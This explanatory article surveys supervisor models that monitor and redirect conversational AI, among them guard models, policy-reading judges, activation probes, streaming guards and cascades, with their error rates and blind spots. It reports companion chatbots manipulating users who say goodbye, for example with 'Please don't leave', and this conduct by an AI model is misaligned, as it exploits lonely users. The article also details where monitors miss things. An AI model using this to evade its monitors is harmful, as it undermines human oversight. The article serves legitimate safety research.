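# Supervisor models for conversational AI: what they can judge, how they guide, and how well they generalise

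## What a supervising model is

A supervisor is a separate AI model that watches a conversational AI (the supervised model) while it talks and can block, correct or redirect what it writes. Some supervisors already work at scale. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that read conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, as they happen. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. Other supervisors exist only as research prototypes, and some deal with less obvious problems, such as a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it.

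Suppose a man who lives alone has spent the evening talking to a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or partner. He writes that his sister has invited him round and he ought to get going. The supervised model drafts a reply: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Before he sees it, the supervisor reads the draft together with his message and scores it as an attempt to stop him leaving. The score is over the limit, so the app drops the draft and asks the supervised model for another, with an instruction to respect the goodbye. The new reply wishes him a good evening at his sister's, and he leaves. If the first draft had respected his goodbye, the supervisor would have let it through.

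The man is fictional, but his chatbot's draft comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which gives it as an example of how companion apps respond to goodbyes. To find out how common such responses are, De Freitas and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, in which a language model played the user, chatted for four rounds and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of these goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics, including guilt and hints that the user was about to miss something.

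The user sends a message, the supervised model drafts a reply, the supervisor judges the draft, and the draft is then released or altered. Real systems rearrange these steps. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor called SHIELD, a general language model given written instructions about five kinds of unhealthy dynamic, including manipulative engagement and the reinforcement of social isolation. SHIELD reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then outputs either a fixed phrase meaning that no intervention is needed or the text of a warning.

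Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, run their supervisor, TrajSafe, before the supervised model drafts its reply. TrajSafe reads the conversation so far and the user's new message, then either passes or writes feedback that enters the supervised model's context as an instruction. They designed it with malicious users in mind, but with any user, a supervisor in that position has to work without access to the reply it is shaping. In the man's case, it would have to predict from a goodbye and the companion's earlier messages that the next reply would be clingy.

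### Monitoring and guiding

Monitoring means judging a message, a reply or a whole conversation, while guiding means changing what the supervised model says next. People often use the word "guardrail" for both without distinguishing them, and Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) object to this in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. They argue that a classifier on its own supplies "a diagnostic signal but not an enforcement mechanism". In their design, a base model proposes replies and an observer checks each one against explicit rules before anyone sees it.

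One of their examples is a rule that a reply to a frustrated user must score at least 0.50 for empathy. If a draft scores 0.21, the observer rejects it and has the base model write another. A draft that scores 0.47 misses by only 0.03, so if the rule has a tolerance of 0.05, the observer releases it and may add a nudge towards warmer replies. Scoring the drafts is monitoring, while rejecting a draft or adding a nudge is guiding, which can go wrong even when the scores are right. For instance, the companion in the opening example could respond to its instruction with a curt reply, or keep clinging to the user in politer words.

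A system can also monitor a conversation and intervene without guiding the model. Anthropic runs a live classifier on Claude.ai that detects talk of suicide and self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support, but the banner doesn't change Claude's replies.

### Other safeguards around the same chatbot

Training is the most familiar alternative. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that took this approach. In a sample exchange, a user says they like talking to an AI more than to real people, and the retrained model replies, without a second model stepping in, that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". OpenAI estimates that the update cut replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%.

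However, training changes what a model tends to write without checking each reply, so some failures remain. In tests that Anthropic ran without a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.5, one of its newest models in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations on the same subject, the figure was 86%. The longer conversations varied in severity, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a supervisor might help close the gap.

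A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the conversation starts. It has the same weakness as training, since nothing checks whether the model followed it. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a care-home resident who wants to chat and asks a robot how it would spend a sunny weekend. The robot replies with the forecast temperatures. In their earlier experiments, language models explicitly told to make small talk still drifted back towards information and assistance as the conversation went on.

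An evaluator grades transcripts after the conversation has ended. To measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Anthropic has one Claude model play out a scenario with the model under test and a second one grade the transcript, with people spot-checking the grades. The same grader could in principle serve as a live supervisor. The main difference is that a live supervisor has to judge the conversation without seeing the rest of it, but while there is still time to help the user.

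Human moderators are better able than any of these to understand an unusual case. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal as a group of experts who review every output, and treat a supervisor's score as an imperfect substitute for their judgement. There is too much text for people to review it all. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In practice, people step in after something has been flagged, or when a pattern shows up across an account.

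Most large services use several of these safeguards at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helps. A chatbot that behaves well under supervision might have behaved just as well without it.

### Counting a supervisor's errors

Many supervisors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Schirmer and colleagues study the plainest version, in which the supervisor estimates at every step how likely the output is to be safe and raises an alarm the first time that estimate drops below a fixed value. To choose the value, the operator takes *n* acceptable conversations that people have already labelled and counts how many of them, *k*, would set off an alarm at each candidate threshold. The operator then picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

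(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the share of false alarms the operator will tolerate. With 99 labelled conversations and a limit of 5%, that allows four false alarms. The limit then holds on average for future conversations, on one condition: they must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

The usual measures of error are easiest to see in a table. Here are 1,000 invented conversations, 20 of them truly problematic.

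| | Supervisor flags | Supervisor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that are problematic, 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of problematic cases that the supervisor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 of 65, or about 25%. Medical writers use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for one minus the false-positive rate.

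Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor. The supervisor in the table is right 94.7% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in an audit of the labels for OpenAI's moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so two labellers could agree almost all the time just because nearly everything was harmless.

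Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, use this formula to criticise how hospitals assess alarms for deteriorating patients. Their example is an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV screening test came back positive. The test caught almost every infection and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had HIV, so her chance of having it was around 4%.

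The same arithmetic applies to SHIELD, which Ben-Zion and colleagues tested on 498 short exchanges they had generated with five language models. It caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate exchanges (59% recall) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones for which it returned a verdict (a 5% false-positive rate). Its precision was 63%, at a base rate of 13%. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed fixed, its precision would change with the base rate. De Freitas and colleagues found that 37% of replies to a user's farewell were manipulative on the companion apps they tested, and at that rate about 87% of SHIELD's flags would be right. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and at that rate roughly one flag in 290 would be right. OpenAI's estimate covers signs of attachment rather than bad replies, so the comparison only gives a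 sense of scale. It still suggests that where an operator uses a supervisor can matter as much as how good the supervisor is.

Lowering the threshold for labelling text unsafe catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models, which are language models or smaller classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on 79,331 samples. Recall ranged from 16% to 84%. Qwen Guard scored highest because its middle label, "controversial", was counted as unsafe. If that label is counted as safe, the model's recall drops to 47% and its false-positive rate drops from 46% to about 7%. Some of the false positives may be borderline cases, since all the safe samples came from a single dataset labelled using an automatic toxicity score. More than half of the benchmark is unsafe, so its precision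 figures would not hold for ordinary traffic.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. The table's 20 problematic and 980 acceptable conversations make 19,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean the supervisor ranks 17,640 of them correctly. A value of 0.50 is no better than guessing. AUROC ignores the base rate, and its average includes thresholds that nobody would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two sample alarm scores with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At workable thresholds, one in nine alerts is correct for the alarm with the higher AUROC, compared with one in three for the other, although the second alarm has lower recall (70% against 85%).

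All of these numbers also depend on someone correctly identifying the problematic cases. One psychotherapist labelled every SHIELD conversation. When OpenAI asked several clinicians to rate the same replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A supervisor tested against human labels can't meaningfully score much higher than the people who supplied them.

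### Origins

The basic design is older than today's chatbots. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) proposed a "safety layer", a classifier that checks both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either looks unsafe, the bot gives a stock line such as "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" The paper warned that too many false flags would spoil the conversation. Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 used such a classifier as a second line of defence, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

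In 2022 Markov and colleagues published OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They had to train it partly on live traffic, because models trained on public datasets did badly on what users sent.

Guard models followed in December 2023, when Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model to moderate prompts and responses (*Llama Guard*, 2023). Earlier moderation tools enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish users' requests from AI responses. Llama Guard takes its list of forbidden categories as part of its input and has separate instructions for judging the user and the AI. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it gives to that word. The team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and kept a quarter of them for testing.

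Whether a supervisor is worth having for the man with the sister still depends on three things: whether it can judge from the conversation alone, without knowing about his week or his family; whether it can guide, so that the reply after a flag is better than the draft before it; and whether it transfers to conversations unlike those its builders had in mind. There is reason to worry about transfer, because when Ben-Zion and colleagues replaced SHIELD with Llama Guard 4, a larger descendant of Meta's 2023 model, it flagged none of the 64 inappropriate conversations.

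## How a supervisor reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 4 probably missed the conversations that SHIELD caught because it was trained on examples of a fixed list of hazards, such as violence and hate speech, and a clingy chatbot doesn't fit any of them. SHIELD's rules are written in its prompt instead.

SHIELD is therefore a policy-reading judge, and Llama Guard 4 is a guard model. A third design, the activation probe, uses the numbers that the supervised model computes while processing the conversation instead of the text itself.

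### Guard models

Developers build a guard model by training an ordinary language model further on labelled exchanges. Each example pairs a conversation *x* with the right label *y*, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that label by reducing the loss −log P(*y* | *x*). Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models trained on more than 1.19 million samples. People labelled some of them, and several larger Qwen models voted on the rest. The team also generated pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

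In use, a guard such as Llama Guard writes its verdict as a single word, and an operator can turn the probabilities of the two possible words into a score:

*s* = log P(unsafe) − log P(safe).

If "unsafe" has probability 0.9 and "safe" has probability 0.1, the score *s* is log 9, or about 2.2. A score of zero means the two words are equally likely, and the operator can set the threshold above or below zero. The score also spreads out probabilities close to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to scores of 4.6 and 6.9, which helps an operator who wants to flag only one conversation in a thousand.

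How strict a guard is depends partly on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made their guard more permissive in borderline cases. They used this effect to train a strict and a lenient version on half of the data, then had both label the other half. They marked samples "controversial", the guard's middle label, wherever the two versions disagreed.

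Whether an operator should count "controversial" as unsafe depends on whose standards apply. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) of 91.4 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, the score is higher if "controversial" counts as safe (81.3) than if it counts as unsafe (68.8). The label gives an operator some control over strictness, but it doesn't let them add new kinds of problems for the guard to detect.

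### Policy-reading judges

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. No general list of hazards includes offering a refund, but a judge that reads its policy from the prompt can use the airline's refund rules.

SHIELD does this with a general model, but developers can also train a model for the task. DynaGuard's basic training loss is

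−log P(*y* | *r*, *x*),

which is the guard model's loss with the rules *r* added. The rules change from one example to the next. Hoover and colleagues wrote or generated 5,000 of them, such as "Do not give discounts", and combined them into 40,000 policies. A model that only memorised a list of bad subjects would do poorly on this data, because the same reply can be fine under one policy and a violation under another.

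A conversation fails if it breaks any rule in the policy. The team had GPT-4o label the training data by checking one rule at a time, since general models do best that way. An operator could do the same in live use, but a policy with ten rules would need ten checks, and the false alarms would add up. If each check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and the mistakes are independent, the ten checks together wrongly flag 9.6%. A newer system, *AdaGuard* (2026), is designed to identify every broken rule.

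OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable judges, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that reason about a developer's policy before giving a label. Developers can read the full reasoning and choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a complete policy for these models. It first defines a request for harmful content, a harmful depiction, and a "benign mention" of a sensitive topic, for instance in news or fiction. It then lists nine kinds of violation, classes everything else as safe, gives six sample messages with the right answers, and sets the output format. A policy for the companion app in the opening example might define a goodbye, forbid the app from responding to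 one with guilt-tripping or pleading, and give a friendly farewell as an example of an acceptable reply.

Developers can also share rules in this form. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of the unsafe samples, while a guard model one-fortieth of its size caught 64%. The gpt-oss-safeguard result varied by topic, from 61% of the samples about suicide and self-harm to only 9% of those with profanity. Most of the benchmark's unsafe labels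 come from an automatic toxicity score, so some of these misses may reflect different standards for whether swearing is unsafe.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula for a linear probe averaged over tokens, which with a constant added is

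*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*.

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* at one layer, and *n* is the number of tokens. The probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples, while the supervised model stays unchanged. The function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns the score *s* into a probability.

Suppose *b* is zero and the five tokens of a short reply contribute −1, 0, 1, 4 and 6. The average is 2, which gives a probability of 88%. If the same five tokens appear in a reply of fifty tokens and each of the other 45 contributes −1, the average drops to −0.7 and the probability to 33%. A supervisor that uses a plain average can therefore miss a short bad passage in a long text.

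Probes add almost no computation, because the supervised model has to compute its activations anyway and a probe only multiplies them by its own weights and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a separate model as capable as the supervised one could double the cost of the service.

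The main drawback of probes is that the operator needs access to the supervised model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so a new version of the chatbot needs a new probe.

### Message, reply or whole exchange

A supervisor that checks only the user's message can run before or alongside the supervised model, and blocking a message can save the computation needed for a reply. But it can't catch a bad reply to a harmless goodbye. A supervisor that checks only replies can't tell whether "Please don't leave" answers a goodbye or is a line in a play the user asked for.

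Anthropic used to run one classifier on the user's message and another on the reply. These Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples, which Anthropic generates from a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which judges the message first and then the reply in the context of the conversation, because some replies look harmless unless you know what the user asked. They didn't need a new training method, since their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

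The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the pair, although the two systems protected different Claude models. It also took about 50% more compute to run, because a larger model now had to process the replies.

To set the threshold, the team ran the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and chose the value at which it would refuse 0.1% of them. This takes much less work than labelling acceptable conversations by hand. Hardly anyone asks about weapons of mass destruction in ordinary conversation, so nearly every refusal is a false alarm and the refusal rate is close to the false-positive rate. The method wouldn't work for companion apps' replies to users saying goodbye. Manipulation is common in those replies, so a supervisor that flagged only 0.1% of them would miss almost all of the manipulative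 ones.

### Verdicts while the reply is being written

Most chatbots show a reply as they write it. If the supervisor waits for the end of the reply, either the user has already seen any bad part or the app has to hold the whole reply back. A streaming supervisor avoids this by giving a verdict after every token.

Qwen Team's streaming guard has a small classifier on top of its last layer that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. To train it, the team had to find where each bad reply became unsafe. They cut the reply after every token and had several language models continue from there. They marked the unsafe part as starting at the first cut where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge, given only the text up to that cut, labelled it unsafe.

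In use, the guard flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look bad, so a single odd token can't stop the reply. The guard scores about two F1 points lower on average than the version that judges complete replies. People also marked the first bad sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time.

Probes can stream too. Cunningham and colleagues train theirs on the average over the last 16 tokens,

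*z*ₜ = (1/16) Σₖ (*w* · *x*ₜ₋ₖ + *b*), with *k* from 0 to 15,

and in live use they switch to a running average that stores only one number between tokens. Their training labels cover whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. A harmful exchange can start innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the innocent part as harmless. They therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ). Tokens that look harmful then dominate the training, and an innocent opening counts for very little. In exchanges labelled harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

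A streaming guard can score well in training while largely ignoring the reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in the first version of their guard. In 98% of its unsafe training examples, the reply was unsafe from the first token, so the guard could usually get the label right from the user's message alone. They tested it on 332 pairs, each made up of a safe and an unsafe reply to the same message. It flagged only the unsafe reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

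To fix this, they trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more replies, including matched pairs and many replies that turn bad partway through. They then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. But they had designed the new examples partly around the guard's mistakes on those benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

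HaloGuard adds little delay. When it monitors 64 replies at once on one high-end chip, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply. It scores one token while the supervised model generates the next, so the user waits only if HaloGuard is slower than the model. But the user still sees any bad text that appears before the flag, which could be the whole of a reply as short as "Please don't leave". Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of text when an operator can't accept any leakage.

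### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap supervisor on everything and an expensive one only on the uncertain cases. The cheap supervisor produces a score *s*, and the operator sets two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂:

- if *s* ≤ *τ*₁, the reply passes;
- if *s* ≥ *τ*₂, the cascade flags it;
- if *s* is in between, the expensive supervisor decides.

If the cheap supervisor costs *c*₁ per reply, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *q* of replies falls between the thresholds, then

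average cost = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂.

Suppose a companion app sends 10,000 replies a day and a policy-reading judge costs 0.2 cents per reply. Judging every reply would cost $20 a day. If a probe with negligible cost passes 9,150 replies, flags 50 and leaves 800 for the judge, the daily cost falls to $1.60, or 0.016 cents per reply. If a guard model costing 0.07 cents per reply does the probe's job equally well, the total is $8.60, including $7 for the guard model.

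The judge can't catch a bad reply that the probe has already passed. Suppose 20 of the app's replies are bad, and the probe passes one, flags four and sends 15 to the judge, which catches 12. The cascade then catches 16 of the 20, and would catch only 19 even with a perfect judge. Lowering *τ*₁ would reduce the number of bad replies the probe passes, but it would also send more replies to the judge.

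Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Cunningham and colleagues use a different rule, in which the first stage never refuses anything by itself. When their probe's score is high enough, a guard model judges the exchange as well, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard's. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the guard. Here are their four systems, with computing cost relative to the oldest:

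| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop in compute from 150 to 27.8, because switching to a newer, more efficient large guard cut compute threefold by itself. The cascade's small guard checked everything and used about 77% of the compute, which is why replacing it with a probe saved so much.

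The last system refuses one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals may be justified, so its false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many bad exchanges got through.

### Choosing a design

| | Guard model | Policy-reading judge | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A second model, often a small one | Usually the highest, especially with reasoning | Almost nothing |
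| Delay | Small if it streams, otherwise a wait for the full reply | A wait for the full reply and any reasoning | Almost none |
| Changing the rules | New labelled examples and retraining | Editing the prompt | New labelled examples and retraining |
| Explaining a verdict | At most a category, such as "violent" | Written reasons | A score |

Retraining a guard model can be quick. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard's two stages on 584,575 examples in under six hours, using two chips. Getting the examples is harder. A judge can apply a new rule immediately, but the operator still needs some labelled conversations to measure how often the judge misapplies it.

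DynaGuard can reason before giving its verdict or explain the verdict afterwards. Skipping the reasoning lowers its average F1 score across seven benchmarks only slightly, from 79.7 to 78.4. But an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so it may not reflect why the model flagged the reply. It can still be useful if it correctly identifies the problem. The supervised model can learn what to change from a note that the companion is pleading with someone who has said goodbye, but not from a probe's score of 2.2.

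## How a verdict is turned into guidance

When a supervisor flags "Please don't leave", the companion app still has to do something about it. Its options, from the mildest to the most forceful, are:

- a hint, which lets the draft go out but gives the supervised model advice for its next turn;
- forced regeneration, in which the app discards the draft and the model writes another, with feedback on what was wrong;
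- a fixed reply that someone wrote in advance, such as "Have a good evening!";
- a handover to another model or to a person;
- silence, where the user gets no reply at all.

The options are ordered by how far they overrule the supervised model, but the most forceful option isn't always best for the user. A fixed goodbye would work well for the man leaving for his sister's, whereas a hint would come too late because he would already have read the plea. The same goodbye would be a terrible answer to someone in despair. Hints suit faults that build up slowly, such as replies that get a little longer and more preachy with every turn.

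### What companies have deployed

Anthropic and OpenAI both use something like a hint. Anthropic's classifiers can add instructions to Claude's prompt, for instance when a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

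OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate. If the gain is relative, it could be a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but that score doesn't measure how often the system failed to write one.

OpenAI also hands some messages to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that, whichever model the user had picked, conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The scope had widened by the end of that month, when Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system might switch models when a conversation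 touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but didn't otherwise notify users, according to the news site The Decoder.

There is some evidence that a better model can rescue a conversation partway through. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which users had described mental health struggles to older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Each model was in effect taking over from another, although Anthropic wasn't studying handovers.

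How much a router helps also depends on the share of relevant conversations it catches. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Moving every such conversation from the older version to the newer one would therefore raise compliance by 14 points, while a router that caught only 60% of them would raise it by about 8. The 60% is hypothetical, because OpenAI hasn't published the real figure in any of these announcements.

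Handover to a person is slower and rarer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up, but none of the chat itself. The feature helps only people who set it up beforehand, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that the setup may be challenging for someone in crisis.

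Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* describes supervisors that check each reply from a company's AI customer service agent as the agent writes it, redirect the agent if it goes off course, and pass the customer to a human when necessary.

| System | What a flag leads to | What the company has disclosed about performance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's router | Another model writes the reply | Scores for GPT-5's replies, none for the router |
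| OpenAI's safety summaries | ChatGPT gets a note about earlier risk | Gains in safe replies, and quality scores for the notes |
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact | Staff review the case and may notify the contact | A target review time |
| Anthropic's crisis banner | Helplines appear beside the chat | Scores for Claude's replies, none for the classifier |
| Sierra's supervisors | The agent changes course or a human takes over | No figures |

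None of these disclosures includes a recall or false-positive rate for the supervisor. In its protocol for users at risk of suicide, Anthropic says only that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, although it has published refusal rates for its weapons classifiers. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

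### The Grounded Observer

Ramnauth and colleagues give a more formal account of what a supervisor should do with its verdicts. They borrow their design, the Grounded Observer, from robotics, where a separate safety layer can stop a robot from making a planned movement, such as reaching for a hot stove.

In their account, a conversation is always in some state *s*, which includes everything said so far and anything else that affects what happens next, such as the user's mood. The supervised model takes an action *a*, usually a reply. The next state is

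*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ),

where *ξ* stands for whatever the system can't control, above all how the user reacts. The designer chooses a safe set *S* of acceptable states. A reply is admissible if it keeps the conversation in the safe set however the user reacts:

*A*(*s*) = {*a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) is in *S* for every possible *ξ*}.

Nobody can compute *A*(*s*) exactly, so the observer uses its own rules to decide which replies to admit. Call that set *O*(*s*). If *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the supervised model writes reply *a*, the supervised system sends it with probability

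*π*′(*a* | *s*) = *π*(*a* | *s*) / *Z* if *a* is in *O*(*s*), and 0 otherwise,

where *Z* is the total probability of all the replies in *O*(*s*). For example, the companion might answer a goodbye with a plea half the time, a warm farewell 30% of the time and a neutral one 20% of the time. If the observer admits only the farewells, *Z* is 0.5, so the warm one now goes out 60% of the time and the neutral one 40%.

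The empathy rule from the first section shows how the observer decides what to admit. The rule applies only when the user's estimated frustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a set level, as it is in the example at 0.82. The observer then computes how far the draft's empathy score *e* falls short, *δ* = 0.50 − *e*, and admits the draft if this deviation is no larger than the tolerance *ε*:

| Empathy score *e* | Deviation *δ* | Verdict if *ε* = 0.05 | Verdict if *ε* = 0.01 |
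|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Admitted, possibly with a hint | Rejected |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |

A designer would use a small tolerance for rules against harmful content and a larger one for style. But a tolerance of a few hundredths only makes sense if the empathy score is that precise. If the same draft could score 0.44 on one run and 0.50 on the next, whether it got a hint or a rejection would depend on chance.

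In *A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), each broken rule also produces a short description, such as "frustration high; empathy insufficient". The observer, itself a language model, turns these descriptions into instructions. After a near miss, it might send the supervised model the instruction "Consider using a gentler tone in your responses." After a serious violation, it requires a new draft and can give several rounds of feedback, up to a fixed limit.

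In the 2026 version, the system can then fall back on a reply or action that the designers prepared for that situation. It can also do this when the observer passes a draft with low confidence, or when two rules conflict, as might happen with a rule to be brief and a rule to acknowledge the user's feelings fully.

### Why detection isn't enough

Ramnauth and colleagues use this framework to argue that detecting bad replies guarantees nothing by itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

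1. Each reply affects where the conversation goes next, so a reply that looks fine can still lead somewhere bad.
2. A conversation is safe only if it stays in the safe set at every turn.
3. A classifier estimates whether a reply breaks the rules, but doesn't change which replies the supervised model sends.
4. So a classifier alone can't keep the conversation in the safe set.
5. If a conversation starts in the safe set and the system sends only admissible replies, the next state is safe too, and so is every state after that.
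6. A guarantee therefore requires a mechanism that restricts the model to admissible replies.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, although a flag can help without restricting the model. For example, a user who sees the crisis banner on Claude.ai may call a helpline.

The fifth step works only if the observer's set *O*(*s*) lies inside the true set *A*(*s*). If the observer is too strict, it rejects some good replies, but the guarantee still holds as long as there is always a reply left to send. If it accepts even one bad reply that the model might write, the guarantee fails. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that their system offers no absolute guarantee, and that enforcement "may fail silently" when the observer misreads the user or the situation.

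An example from Ramnauth and colleagues shows how this can happen even when the observer scores a draft correctly. A user tells a mental-health chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. The draft reply is sympathetic and suggests getting some rest and returning to the problem tomorrow. It contains nothing forbidden, so an observer that checks only the draft would let it through, although the user may be in immediate danger. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest having a model simulate the user's likely next messages and rejecting drafts that often lead to a crisis in the simulations. The simulated user would have to be realistic, though, and every simulation takes time.

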